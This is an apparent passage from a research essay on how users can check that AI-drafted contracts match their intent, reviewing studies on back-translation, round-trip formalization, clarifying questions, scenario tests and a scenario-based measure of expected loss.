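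| Sentence | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with a quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| How to take two antibiotics | 94.3% | 53.5% |
| "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" | 91% | 37% |
| Medication for an epilepsy patient (life-threatening error) | 97% | 80% |

Across all 28 sentences, however, a score that combined accuracy with confidence rose significantly for physicians who had the quality ratings and barely changed for those who had back-translations. The ratings helped more with good translations, and back-translation helped more with bad ones.

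Someone about to sign a contract would probably accept that trade, since a bad clause can do far more harm than an unnecessary question. But a false alarm can lead a designer to object to a sound clause, and the model may then change it, because models sometimes revise correct text in response to mistaken complaints.

*Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) tested the same kind of decision with people who spoke only English. According to Oksanen's summary, they decided whether a Spanish translation was fit to share, with one of four kinds of feedback or none. Back-translation improved their decisions the most. It also led to less over-reliance than a language model's explanations did (7.2% against 13.3%). This gives the designer some reason to ask a model "What does this contract do?" rather than "Is this contract all right?"

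Together, these studies suggest that back-translation helps people reject a bad text more than it helps them write a good one. The weaker help with writing matters less in contract drafting, where the user can leave the rewriting to the AI system.

### Comparing a specification with the request

Formal specifications, like legal drafts, are often unreadable to the people who know what they want. Amster and colleagues give the example of a request to sort a list, where the specification requires the output to be in increasing order but doesn't require it to contain the same items as the original. A program that always returns an empty list therefore satisfies the specification, and a computer can prove that it does.

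They tested their tool on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. Each method's score is the average of the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of faulty ones it caught.

| Method | Score across the four languages |
|---|---|
| One model compares the request with the specification | 79.6–84.0% |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewordings and common errors | 83.0–88.9% |
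| One model restates the specification, another compares | 87.9–93.1% |

Restating added 4.2 to 6.0 points when both methods had the same list. Most of that gain came from fewer false alarms. In Lean, one of the languages, restating caught fewer of the faulty specifications than direct comparison with the list (88.4% against 95.9%).

The advantage was also smaller for stronger models. The researchers tried four models for the comparison step, in a version of the tool that showed them both the specification and the restatement. The strongest model did about as well with a single direct comparison as with the tool.

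An earlier test, which Amster and colleagues cite, favoured direct comparison. *Mathesis*, a 2025 paper on translating mathematics into formal language, compared a round trip with giving a model both texts. The round trip scored 0.65 on F1, a 0-to-1 score that missed cases and false reports both lower, and direct comparison scored 0.85. The two papers used different models and different kinds of error, which may explain their opposite results, but strong models seem to need the restatement less.

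Users need a plain-language restatement more than a strong model does, because they cannot compare their request with a contract they don't understand. They can also catch mistakes that no model could find from the request alone. A man making a will might remember his stepsons when he reads a list of the people who inherit, even though he never mentioned them in the request. A user can read a restatement and also ask a strong model to compare the draft with the request.

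### Letting the user accept or revise

Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, argue that even a perfect translator would make mistakes, because people often leave out part of what they intend when they write. Their system translates requirements for machines such as drones and self-driving cars into signal temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen and when, and then restates each formula in plain English. The user accepts the restatement or explains what is wrong.

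In one example, a user wants a projector blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The restatement of the first formula shows that it only requires the blind to be closed at some point in those five minutes. The user replies that being closed at one instant is not enough, and the next formula is correct.

Ye and Yin tested the loop on 500 requirements. The four strongest models translated 81.4% to 89.0% of them correctly on the first attempt, and 98.0% to 99.2% with up to ten rounds of feedback. But a language model played the user in these tests, whereas a person might get bored or skip a sentence. Experts checked 634 specifications that the system had accepted and confirmed 629.

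With real participants, the system reached an accepted specification in 202 of 280 sessions (72.1%). The four strongest models did so in 92.5% to 100% of their sessions, usually with no more than one or two corrections. Acceptance shows only that the restatement satisfied the participant, who may have missed errors in it.

When Ye and Yin replaced the feedback with a bare message that the formula was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 to 26.5 points. So the designer should get a much better result by saying "I want to keep the deposit whoever cancels" than by saying "Clause (b) is wrong, try again."

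Weak models sometimes couldn't use good feedback. One user gave a small model four conditions for a delivery robot. The restatements showed that three were missing, and the user repeated the missing conditions each time, but the model produced the same incomplete formula from the fourth round to the tenth. The user could spot these omissions because they already knew all four conditions.

An earlier tool, nl2spec, built by Matthias Cosler and colleagues in 2023, pairs fragments of the user's description with fragments of the formula and lets the user correct each pair, according to Ye and Yin. Ye and Yin object that users then have to think about the structure of the formula, which people without training find hard. A contract tool that linked each phrase of the request to a clause might be easier to follow, because contract clauses are at least in English. But if a clause came from no phrase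 in the request, the user would have nothing to compare it with.

### Checking coverage in both directions

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes a check for such additions. The paper's tool, Monty, translates English statements about what a piece of Java code should do into a form that a computer can test. To check a translation, Monty restates it in English and splits both the restatement and the original into clauses. A model then scores the restatement on whether it includes each clause of the original and whether it adds anything. Monty repeats the scoring eight times and rejects translations whose average score falls below a threshold.

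Looking for each part of the request in the restatement would reveal omissions, such as the employee's complaint not asking for the job back. Tracing each part of the restatement back to the request would reveal additions, such as the indemnity in clause (c), which nothing in the designer's request led to. The second check is therefore a promising way to find silent defaults. But most clauses in a normal contract have no counterpart in a short request, so the designer would get a long list with the indemnity among routine terms like the notice address and the governing law. The tool would also have to rank the additions by what they could cost.

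Liu and colleagues tested Monty on 541 tasks. On the main set of 416, 91.6% of the results it returned with a small model were correct, compared with 75.0% of that model's first attempts. With a larger model, the figures were 92.8% and 85.3%. Monty also runs the code on test inputs and sometimes returns no answer, so the coverage check alone does not explain the improvement.

On its own, the check distinguished correct translations from incorrect ones only slightly better than a direct comparison did. It scored 0.659 against 0.622, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

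### A round trip through Texas law

The test most relevant to legal drafting comes from *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), which used 150 statutory rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code. For each rule, a language model wrote a logical formula, restated the formula in English, and wrote a second formula from the restatement alone. A program called a solver then looked for any situation in which the two formulas would give different answers. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent.

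The formulas matched for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the code. When they didn't, a model diagnosed which step had failed and tried to repair it, up to three times. The match rate then rose to between 79% and 86%. GPT-5.2 diagnosed failures poorly and identified the first step as the cause nearly every time. When Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed GPT-5.2's errors instead, 91% to 95% of the rules matched.

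Every repair method failed on twenty-six rules for at least one of the models. Some of these rules contained exceptions that the English restatement turned into positive rules, which gave the second formula the opposite meaning. Others combined several conditions, or set a limit that depended on something else, and the dependency disappeared. Contracts often contain such provisions. A clause might let the designer keep the deposit "unless the Designer gives notice within seven days of receiving it", and a restatement that omitted the exception would change who gets the $1,000.

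Amrollahi and colleagues call a matching round trip necessary but not sufficient. If every step preserves the meaning, the first and second formulas must agree, so a mismatch proves that some step went wrong. But the formulas can also agree when both are wrong. If the first formula drops a condition, the restatement won't contain it, and neither will the second formula.

Clause (a) of the designer's contract would pass a check that translates it into plain language and back. A model could restate it as "The client owns the logo as soon as it exists." Another model, asked for a clause with that result, would again assign the rights on creation. The draft and the restatement match, so only a comparison with what the designer wants can reveal that both are wrong.

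Consistent with this account, a separate automatic check of meaning still flagged about 16% of the rules that had passed. It flagged rules that had failed 1.4 to 2.5 times as often, so a match is some evidence that a rule has the intended meaning.

One of the researchers judged 25 initial formulas without knowing which had passed. One of the 14 passing formulas had a minor flaw, compared with three of the 11 failing ones. The sample is small, but eight of the 11 failures had started from a faithful formula, so the meaning must have changed later. Similarly, a restatement that looks wrong to the designer may come from a good clause. Before requesting a change, the designer should ask the model to quote the words it relied on.

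### What does not carry over to contracts

Several of these lessons apply directly to contracts. The model that restates the draft should work from the draft alone, the user should explain what is wrong, and the comparison should cover both missing and added terms. The high success rates are less likely to carry over, because formal languages have two advantages that contracts lack.

A solver can prove that two formulas are equivalent, but no such procedure exists for ordinary contract language. Two versions of a refund clause may look alike and still differ in some unusual case. Another language model can compare them, but it may also make mistakes. In Oksanen's study, a model acting as judge treated most pairs of "must" and "should" as equivalent. In a contract, changing "must" to "should" turns the client's obligation to pay into a recommendation.

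A formula also contains its whole meaning, including every threshold, time limit and logical link. Ye and Yin's restatements agreed with experts' judgments in 398 of 400 cases, and Ye and Yin attribute this reliability to the formulas' structure. But a contract's effect also depends on law outside the text, so a restatement of the Los Angeles bakery's contract could correctly report the ban on working for another bakery without mentioning that the ban is void.

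Plain language also loses detail. A payment clause might read, "The Client shall pay within 30 days of receiving a correct invoice, except for any amount it disputes in good faith." This would naturally be shortened to "The client pays within 30 days." A designer would accept that version and learn about the exception only when a client disputed a charge.

In the smart-contract study by Goel and colleagues, programs rebuilt from plain-English descriptions behaved like the originals only about half the time. This gives an idea of how much a plain-language description can lose, though some of the loss happened in the rebuilding.

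When a contract is vague, a plain-language restatement can be clearer than the contract itself. "You refund any work the client hasn't approved" sounds definite, but clause (b) leaves open whether a friendly email counts as approval. The experiments on legal advice suggest that people tend to trust fluent text, so a clear restatement of a bad contract could leave the designer more confident than if they hadn't checked it at all.

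The designer might reduce these losses by asking the restating model to keep every exception, flag ambiguous words, state the most that each clause could cost, and list common protections that the contract lacks. For clause (c), the model might write, "If another company sues over the logo, you pay all of the client's losses. There is no limit, so this could be far more than your $2,000 fee." The designer could respond to that without knowing the word "indemnity". This restatement is also close to testing the draft against scenarios, because it describes what would happen in a particular situation.

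## Questions, test cases and formal models as other ways to check

A plain-language restatement can help the designer only once a draft exists. Users can also answer questions before drafting starts, test the draft against specific situations, have part of it turned into rules a computer can run, or send it to a lawyer with a record of what they want.

### Questions before drafting

In this method, the system lists the points that such a document normally settles but the request leaves open. It asks the user about the most important ones, drafts the document from the answers, and lists the points it decided without asking.

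Choosing the questions is the hard part, because a logo contract may leave fifty points open and the designer may have patience for five questions. One way to rank them is to multiply three estimates: the chance that the usual term is wrong for this user, the chance that the situation arises, and the money at stake if it does. Here are some invented figures for the designer:

| Question | Usual term is wrong | Situation arises | At stake | Product |
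|---|---|---|---|---|
| If another company sues the client over the logo, how much should you pay? | 80% | 1% | $40,000 | $320 |
| Who owns the sketches the client didn't choose? | 50% | 10% | $500 | $25 |
| Which state's law applies? | 20% | 5% | $500 | $5 |

A model could only guess at such figures, but the ranking can be right even when they are far off. The lawsuit question would still come first if its true product were a tenth as large. However, the ranking leaves out anything users value for non-financial reasons, such as the landlord's wish that a sister feel free to leave.

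Other questions deserve priority because one answer changes many clauses. Two examples that take seconds to answer are "Are you the buyer or the seller?" and "Where is your business?" The first could have prevented the software contract that favoured the wrong side, and the second could have prevented the Los Angeles bakery's void ban on working for rivals.

Models are still inconsistent at asking clients the right questions. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turned 461 Chinese and US court cases into simulated consultations. A model played the lawyer and could send the client up to ten messages before writing a legal memo. The client described events as a layperson would, sometimes wrongly. Legal experts had listed the questions a lawyer should ask in each case, and a panel of AI judges checked whether the model asked them. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 57.6%, and several other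 leading models scored about 36%.

The models were better at including facts in the memo than at asking questions. GLM-5.1 included 76.6% of the facts but scored only 36.0% on asking, so a memo can look well informed even when the model skipped important questions. Models also did worse with clients who deferred to the lawyer or were reluctant to talk. Many non-expert users probably resemble the deferential clients, since not knowing what matters is why they turn to an AI system.

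*PLawBench* includes a similar task, with 60 Chinese consultations that leave out decisive facts. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 79.6%, and GPT-4o scored 47.9%. *LexPilot* (2026) separates the ability to ask useful questions from the decision to ask. Under its original prompt, models could predict a verdict without asking for clarification, so the researchers added an instruction to ask. Even with that instruction, models did markedly worse on service contracts, which would include a logo job, than on most other kinds of case.

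Users can give that instruction themselves: "Before you draft anything, ask me what a lawyer would ask." It may also reduce what *PLawBench* calls "blind compliance", in which a model drafts a lawsuit as told even though the client has no right to bring it or has chosen the wrong court.

A system that stops asking questions before it has all the information can still mark what is missing. In *LegalWorld* (2026), a simulated legal environment, the drafting prompt instructs the model not to keep asking questions indefinitely but to write the document and mark missing information "to be supplemented". A marked blank is safer than a silent default because the user can see it, but the model can mark a blank only if it detects that something is missing.

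### Fixed questionnaires

Form-filling services asked users questions long before language models existed. A lawyer decides in advance what to ask and which text each answer produces, and software such as HotDocs assembles the document. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2026) reports that LawHelp Interactive, a free US service, has produced over a million document packages a year for the last several years.

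A fixed questionnaire doesn't rely on the user or a model to raise a point. If a will service asks every customer about stepchildren, a man who raised two stepsons gets the question even if he didn't think to mention them, and the service inserts wording that a lawyer wrote for his answer. But the questionnaire covers only what its author anticipated, and it gives little help with a blank box labelled "Describe what happened."

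Lauritsen and Westermann tested whether GPT-4o could write the questions instead. They gave it the requirements for three documents and five incomplete texts for each. It wrote questions about the missing information, received answers and produced a corrected version.

| Document | Questions covered every gap | Final text followed the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to a landlord about a problem in a flat | 100% | 100% |
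| Sale contract | 80% | 80% |
| Employment contract from a template | 100% | 20% |

With five texts per document, each failure counts for 20 points, and GPT-4o is an old model. Still, in the employment contract, the model often changed wording that the template was meant to keep fixed, for instance by adding a start date. Good questions do not solve that problem. The model also asked useful unplanned questions, such as what would happen if the buyer of a bike never picked it up.

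The two approaches can therefore be combined. A fixed list of questions can cover the decisions that every customer faces, a model can follow up on unusual answers, and ordinary software can insert the approved clauses so that no model can reword them.

Asking the user questions prevents mistakes that come from missing information, but it can't detect a draft that ignores the answers or a later edit that damages a good clause.

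### Testing the draft on situations

A scenario test checks what the finished document would do:

1. A model lists situations the document may have to govern, and the user adds any that worry them.
2. The user records the result they want in each, before seeing what the draft would do.
3. A model that has only the draft and the scenarios works out each result and quotes the words that produce it.
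4. The system reports every mismatch, and every situation in which the draft's result is uncertain.
5. After each revision, the system runs all the scenarios again.

Two scenarios show how this works on the designer's contract:

| Situation | What the designer wants | What the draft does |
|---|---|---|
| The client pays the $1,000 deposit, sees three sketches, accepts none, and gives two weeks' notice | The designer keeps the $1,000 | Clause (b) requires the designer to refund fees for unaccepted work, so probably the whole $1,000 |
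| Another company sues the client for copying its logo, and the client loses $40,000 | The designer pays at most the $2,000 fee | Clause (c) has no cap, so the designer may owe $40,000 |

The designer already had a view on the first situation, but had not decided what they wanted in the second until the scenario gave a sum of money for it.

Changing one fact in a scenario can also expose vague wording. If the client had praised the second sketch and asked to see it in green before giving notice, the system should report the result as uncertain. Scenarios can also reveal omissions. Suppose an employee wants their job back, but the complaint asks only for lost wages. When asked "You win on every point. What happens next?", the employee should answer "I get my job back", while the answer based on the draft should be "You receive money".

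The method fails if nobody thinks of the right situation. If a test of the will mentions only "your children", it won't reveal that the stepsons inherit nothing. The third step can also fail, because a model has to predict what a court would do with the clause.

### How programmers approve tests

Programmers face a similar problem when a model writes code they would struggle to check line by line. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a system in which the programmer judges examples of what the code does. The model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each pairing an input with an output. The user says whether an output is right, and the system discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

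*Intent Formalization* (2026) illustrates this with a request to find the elements that two lists share. The request doesn't specify whether an element that appears twice in both lists should appear once or twice in the result. A user who rejects an example with duplicates settles that question.

TiCoder runs every test on every candidate program and asks the user first about the test that splits them most evenly into passes and failures. Its score for a test is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger one. If three of six programs pass, the score is 3/3 = 1, and either answer eliminates half of them. If five pass, the score is 1/5 = 0.2. If all six pass, the score is 0/6 = 0, and a "yes" would eliminate none of them.

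Fifteen programmers tried to pick the correct program from five suggestions, or to say that none was correct. They succeeded 40% of the time without tests and 84% of the time when they approved or rejected tests. When they had to supply the output themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, not significantly more often than without tests. Approving or rejecting tests also cut their reported mental effort from 45 to 28 on a 100-point scale.

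In one task, everyone who saw a correct output approved it, but half of those who had to work out the output themselves got it wrong. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved a wrong output if shown one. When a user answers wrongly, TiCoder discards the correct program.

The designer may struggle to say from scratch what the result should be, but may also be too quick to accept whatever the draft provides. Multiple choice is a reasonable compromise. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues propose it for programs in *Choose, Don't Label*, because people often mislabel examples. The designer could choose between paying all of the client's losses, paying up to the fee, and paying nothing, without knowing which option the draft contains.

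### Choosing between examples in temporal logic

Engineers use temporal logic, the type of formal language in Ye and Yin's tests, to specify systems such as autopilots. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTEMIS, a tool that generates many possible readings of a requirement. It then shows the user short timelines that fit some readings but not others, and the user accepts or rejects each timeline.

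For example, a rule that takes effect when a sensor exceeds its limit could apply the first time or every time. The two readings give different results on a timeline in which the sensor exceeds its limit twice. A late-payment fee in a contract raises the same question when a client pays late twice.

Each timeline ARTEMIS asks about eliminates about half of the remaining readings, so ten readings need about four questions and a thousand need about ten. In tests on real requirements, ARTEMIS never needed more than 11 timelines, while an earlier tool needed up to 93. The tests used a simulated user who always answered according to an expert's specification, so they don't show how well people would answer.

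*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, describes trials of a related tool called PICK. Participants either chose directly from a list of candidate rules or judged concrete examples until the tool had narrowed the list. Each group had 50 people. The last column gives ranges because two groups judged examples.

| Task | Chose from the list | Judged examples |
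|---|---|---|
| Who may read and edit accounting documents | 40% correct | 66–70% |
| Who may view and grade assignments | 46% | 66–68% |
| Who may change servers and firewalls | 46% | 60–64% (not significant) |
| Pattern for valid dates, with no correct candidate | 26% | 66–70% |
| Pattern for variable names | 50% | 58% (not significant) |

The access rules are most like contracts, since they state who may do what and under which conditions. The dates task is also relevant because a model's drafts may all be wrong. In that task, most people who judged examples discovered that none of the patterns was right, whereas most people who read the list chose a wrong one or gave up.

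PICK also allows for users' mistakes. It removes a candidate only after two answers count against it, and users can say they are unsure. When one answer was enough to remove a candidate, many more people in the pilot studies eliminated every candidate. A contract tool should probably allow for mistakes too, by asking about an important result twice, with different facts.

In a third trial, novices reached the right temporal logic formula 56% of the time by judging timelines. In two earlier studies of the same problems, people trained in the logic were right 43% and 44% of the time, but they had to write the formulas themselves, which is harder. The novices did significantly better on only one of the three problems.

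### What changes when the text is a contract

A contract tool could use the central idea by writing six drafts from the designer's request and finding situations where they lead to different outcomes. If the deposit is refundable under three drafts but not under the other three, the request left that point open and the designer should decide it.

This approach can miss a silent default that all the drafts share. If every draft contains an uncapped indemnity, they all give the same result when another company sues, so the scenario scores 0 and the designer never sees it. ARTEMIS has a similar limit. For about 14% of requirements, no acceptable reading appeared among the first 1,000 candidates, and the researchers had to add readings written by experts. A contract tool could partly solve this by deliberately writing variants, such as one draft with a capped indemnity and one with no indemnity.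 It should also ask about situations that could cost the user a lot, even when every draft agrees.

There is also no machine that gives the right answer for a contract, because only a court can say for certain what clause (b) does. The quoted words help because they at least let the designer see that the refund depends on "unaccepted".

### Writing part of the document as rules

Some clauses are precise enough for a person or model to turn into a program. They can then run the program on many sets of facts and look for unwanted results, contradictions and cases that no rule covers.

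In 2021, Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented Catala, a programming language designed for legislation with rules of this kind, such as tax law. A lawyer and a programmer work through a statute together and put the code for each provision next to its text. Like many statutes, Catala lets a general rule apply unless an exception does. If two exceptions apply to the same facts and neither has priority, the program reports a conflict instead of choosing one. When its creators used Catala to write out the rules for French family benefits, they found a bug in the official implementation.

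The designer's refund clause could be written as a formula: refund = fees paid − fees for accepted work. If the client has paid $1,000 and accepted nothing, the refund is $1,000. The designer wanted it to be $0 whatever the client had accepted, so one calculation is enough to show that the clause doesn't say what the designer meant.

Rules are especially good at revealing conflicts between clauses. In the landlord's lease, one rule lets the tenant leave in any month and another forbids it before month twelve. For month three, the program returns both "yes" and "no", even if the clauses are pages apart. It could also show the father that leaving his daughter the house conflicts with equal shares unless she pays her brother. For a tax return, software can calculate the bill with and without itemised deductions and show which is lower.

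Other clauses are hard to turn into code. "The Designer shall use reasonable efforts to deliver by 1 June" contains no test a computer can run. The programmer can have the program ask someone whether the efforts were reasonable, but then a person still has to make the judgment. Or the programmer can substitute something measurable, such as twenty hours of work a week, but that changes the deal. "Good faith", "material breach" and "accepted" raise the same difficulty.

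This difficulty is more serious when a program carries out the contract. The program could hold the client's second $1,000 and release it once the client confirms that the logo is acceptable. If the client refuses out of spite, the program keeps holding the money, whereas a judge could find that the logo plainly met the brief.

Somebody must also check that the rules match what the user wants. A formal proof can't establish this, as the list-sorting example showed. Amster and colleagues' test set includes, in the part written in the language Dafny, 182 pairs in which the specification didn't match the request, and every program still passed verification. The designer can't read the code either, so the practical check is to run scenarios and look at the results. A lawyer then has to confirm that the program applies the clauses as a court would.

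That is too much work for one $2,000 contract. It makes more sense for tax software, or for a company that sells the same lease to thousands of landlords and can spread the cost.

### A limited review by a lawyer

A user who can't afford to have a lawyer write the whole document can buy a smaller service. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, lawyers may limit the scope of their work if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent. The user sends the draft, the scenarios with the results they want, and any mismatches already found. They can then ask three specific questions:

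- Would the draft produce these results under the law that applies here?
- Is any clause void or unusually risky?
- Which situation is missing from the list?

The last question is probably the most valuable. A lawyer who drafts wills is likely to ask about stepchildren, and one who advises freelancers is likely to ask about the portfolio.

LawHelp Interactive already lets a legal-aid lawyer or other advocate review and edit a user's answers. Lauritsen and Westermann suggest also giving the reviewer an automatic assessment of the draft. This could speed up the review, but a reviewer who checks only the problems it lists may miss others. Since the user pays for a short review, the lawyer may also miss a fact that a full interview would have brought out.

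### Writing the purpose into the document

The user can also state the intended results in the document itself. The designer's contract might begin, "The parties intend that the client will own the logo only after paying the full $2,000, and that the designer will keep the deposit whichever party ends the contract."

Unlike a private prompt, this statement reaches the other side before signing. A client who expected a refund can therefore object while the parties can still settle the disagreement.

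Recitals, the introductory statements in a legal document, have limited legal force. In *Ex parte Dawes* (1886), the English Court of Appeal explained that a clear recital can settle the meaning of an ambiguous operative clause, the kind that creates rights and duties. If both are clear but conflict, the operative clause prevails. American courts generally take a similar approach.

The statement would therefore help the designer with clause (b), where it is unclear whether "fees for unaccepted work" includes a deposit. It would probably not override clause (a), because "upon creation" is clear. But unlike the prompt, the statement would be a document signed by the client that records what both of them intended, which would be strong evidence if the designer asked a court for reformation.

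### When the plain version and the clauses conflict

Some contracts include a plain-language summary next to the formal clauses. This helps readers, but the summary may conflict with the clauses.

The US Supreme Court considered such a conflict in *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (2011). American law requires employers to give employees an understandable summary of their pension plan, and CIGNA's summary had misled employees about a change to their plan. The Court held that the summary was not itself part of the plan's terms. One reason was that if summaries were binding, the people writing them might use legal language to be safe, and employees would lose the simple explanation. The Court also indicated that the employees might have other remedies, including reformation.

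That reasoning suits a long document that experts maintain. It is less convincing for the designer and the client, who may have read and understood only the summary. If the formal clauses prevail, they are bound by a text that neither had in mind. But if the summary always prevails, they may lose exceptions they need, such as a client's right to withhold a disputed amount.

They could deal with this by adding a short list of agreed results to the contract and stating that the list prevails over the other clauses on the points it covers. The list should contain complete results, such as "If the client has paid less than $2,000, the designer owns the logo", and not general aims, such as "The contract is fair to both sides." Most of it could come from the scenarios the designer has already answered. The Indian Contract Act of 1872 uses a similar technique, following many of its rules with short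 illustrations of how they apply.

For a small job, a single text in plain language would be simpler still. A web shop has less freedom to choose which text prevails. In the EU and the UK, if a consumer term is ambiguous, the meaning most favourable to the consumer applies, so a summary that is more generous than the detailed terms may well bind the shop's owner.

### Which method suits which departure

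Some methods work much better than others at catching a given kind of departure from what the user meant. Which method suits which kind is inferred from how the methods work, because the trials above did not test them on contracts that people had asked an AI system to write.

| Departure | Most promising check | How it can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Changed condition | Scenario test | The model misreads the clause |
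| Contradicted wish | Scenario test | The wording is vague enough to support both results |
| Omitted point | Questions before drafting, then a scenario test | Nobody raises the point |
| Silent default | Scenarios chosen by what they could cost | The situation seems too unlikely to include |
| Term of art | Fixed questionnaire or lawyer | The user leaves out a key fact, such as having stepchildren |
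| Conflicting clauses | Executable rules | One clause depends on a term such as "reasonable" |
| Wrong jurisdiction | A question about location, then a lawyer | The business operates in several places |
| Wrong side | A question about the user's role | The model knows the role but still copies a one-sided clause |
| Unwanted change in a later edit | Running every scenario again | No scenario covers the changed clause |

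## How fidelity to intent could be measured

To find out how much a restatement, a scenario test or a lawyer's review improves a contract, researchers need to measure how closely the contract matches what the user wanted, before and after the check. No such measure seems to exist for ordinary contracts. Going by the definition of intent fidelity, it would need a list of situations, the result the user wants in each, and the result the document would give.

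The closest existing measure comes from the smart-contract study by Goel and colleagues. They distinguish between what a program's author wanted, what a written specification requires, and what an existing program does. Their scores measure agreement with existing programs, so they reflect intent only where the existing program did what its author wanted. A measure for contracts should start from the user's own answers.

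### A score built from scenarios

Let S be a set of scenarios that do not overlap and together cover everything that might happen under the document. For each scenario s in S:

- w(s) is the result the user wants.
- d(s) is the result the document gives, meaning what a court would hold.
- m(s) is 0 if w(s) and d(s) match, and 1 if they do not.
- p(s) is the probability that the scenario happens.
- L(s) is what the mismatch would cost the user.

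The expected loss E is the sum, over all scenarios in S, of probability times mismatch times loss:

E = Σ p(s) × m(s) × L(s)

A document that always gives the user the result they want has an expected loss of zero. Here is the calculation for the designer's logo contract, with invented probabilities and losses:

| Scenario | Probability | The designer wants | The draft gives | Loss | Contribution to E |
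|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client pays on time | 0.85 | The client owns the logo | The same | None | $0 |
| The client withholds the balance | 0.06 | The designer still owns the logo | The client owns it | $1,000 | $60 |
| The client cancels | 0.06 | The designer keeps the deposit | The designer refunds it | $1,000 | $60 |
| The designer stops before delivering any work, and the client waives the refund | 0.02 | The designer keeps the deposit | The same | None | $0 |
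| Another company sues the client over the logo | 0.01 | The designer pays at most the fee | The designer pays everything | $50,000 | $500 |

The same draft can receive four very different scores, depending on the measure. It matches the designer's wishes in two of five scenarios, which gives a score of 0.40 by count and 0.87 when the scenarios are weighted by probability. Its expected loss is $620, and its worst single loss is $50,000.

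The designer had no view about lawsuits when asking for the contract. If a researcher leaves out the lawsuit for that reason, the expected loss falls to $120.

### What each number hides

The score by count depends on how finely someone divides the situations. A researcher could split "the client pays on time" into payment by card, by cheque, by bank transfer and so on. Adding ten such rows would raise the score from 0.40 to 0.80, even though the contract is the same.

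The score of 0.87 looks good mainly because most clients pay on time. Almost any contract would give the designer the right result in those cases, so 0.85 of the 0.87 doesn't distinguish this draft from most others. Removing the indemnity, the one clause that could bankrupt the designer, would raise the score by only 0.01.

Expected loss takes the stakes into account, but it is an average. A designer would actually lose nothing, $1,000 or $50,000, and a freelancer with $5,000 in savings may care much more about losing $50,000 than the $620 average suggests. Most of that $620 also depends on a guess that the chance of a lawsuit is 1%. If the chance were 0.2%, the expected loss would be $220. L(s), like the ranking of questions before drafting, also leaves out anything without a price.

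The worst case ignores probability. Correcting the ownership and refund clauses would leave it at $50,000, and someone can always raise it by imagining a larger lawsuit.

Leaving out the lawsuit can change whether hiring a lawyer looks worthwhile. An hour of a lawyer's time at $345 is worth buying if it removes $620 of expected loss, but not if it removes only $120. The designer's real exposure is the same whether or not the score counts the lawsuit. Intent, as defined here, includes what users decide later on points they had not settled, so the lawsuit belongs in the score once somebody has asked the designer about it. It would be clearest to report separately the $120 from clauses that contradict what the designer already wanted and the $500 from a term the designer would reject if asked.

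### Asking people what they want without steering them

The accuracy of the column for what the user wants depends on the questions used to fill it in. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with advance directives, in which people state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, gave each of 179 patients with advanced cancer in Shandong, China, one of four versions of the form. Two versions had an option already marked, which patients could cross out.

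When the form listed life-extending care first, 37.2% of patients chose it. When the form also preselected it, 66.0% did. Preselecting comfort-oriented care raised the share who chose it from 16.3% to 32.6%. The order of the options had much less effect, changing only two specific choices about palliative care.

Ye and colleagues conclude that these patients had no deep-seated preferences. But the groups were small, with 43 to 50 patients each, and some patients may have taken the mark for the hospital's advice. Either way, if a form for checking contracts showed the designer the draft's own answer and asked for confirmation, the form itself could produce some of the matches it recorded.

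The interviewer should ask before the user has seen any draft, with no answer preselected and "I have no view" as an option. The interviewer should also mention that the other side has to sign the contract. Otherwise the designer may reasonably say they want to pay nothing in a lawsuit, when they would accept a cap to get the job.

Asking users some questions again a week later would show how stable their answers are. If users give the same answer only 90% of the time, a draft that matches 90% of their first answers may be about as good as anyone can expect.

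A simulated user is cheaper but introduces its own errors. In the smart-contract study, one model described each program and another, which could read the program, played the client. The model that played the client also compared 100 of the descriptions with their programs and found at least one contradiction in 76. The simulated client's answers therefore partly corrected mistakes that the study's setup had created. Goel and colleagues call the resulting gains optimistic and say the most important next step is a study with human authors.

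### Situations the user never imagined

The score can depend more on which scenarios are chosen than on how good the draft is. Research on how well relatives predict a patient's wishes gives an idea of the size of this effect. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies with 151 hypothetical scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. The surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68% of the time overall and 78.4% of the time on a subset of the scenarios, probably because those were easier. In one 1997 study listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, accuracy ranged from 17% to 97% depending on the scenario.

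Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a crude rule based on opinion surveys. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. On the easier scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and did as well as people who knew the patient.

A high score can therefore come entirely from most people wanting the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* gives an example from 200 pairs of patients and surrogates who considered treatment for a stroke. In one scenario, 97.5% of the patients and 97.5% of the surrogates said yes to a clot-dissolving drug. At those rates, they would agree 95.1% of the time even if the surrogates' answers were unrelated to the patients'. They actually agreed 96% of the time, so kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement,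 was only 0.18.

Goel and colleagues found the same thing in their smart-contract study, where they planted common mistakes in existing programs. A model given the program's description caught 94.3% of the mistakes. A model given only the names of the program's functions still caught 87.5%, because it could draw on what such programs normally do.

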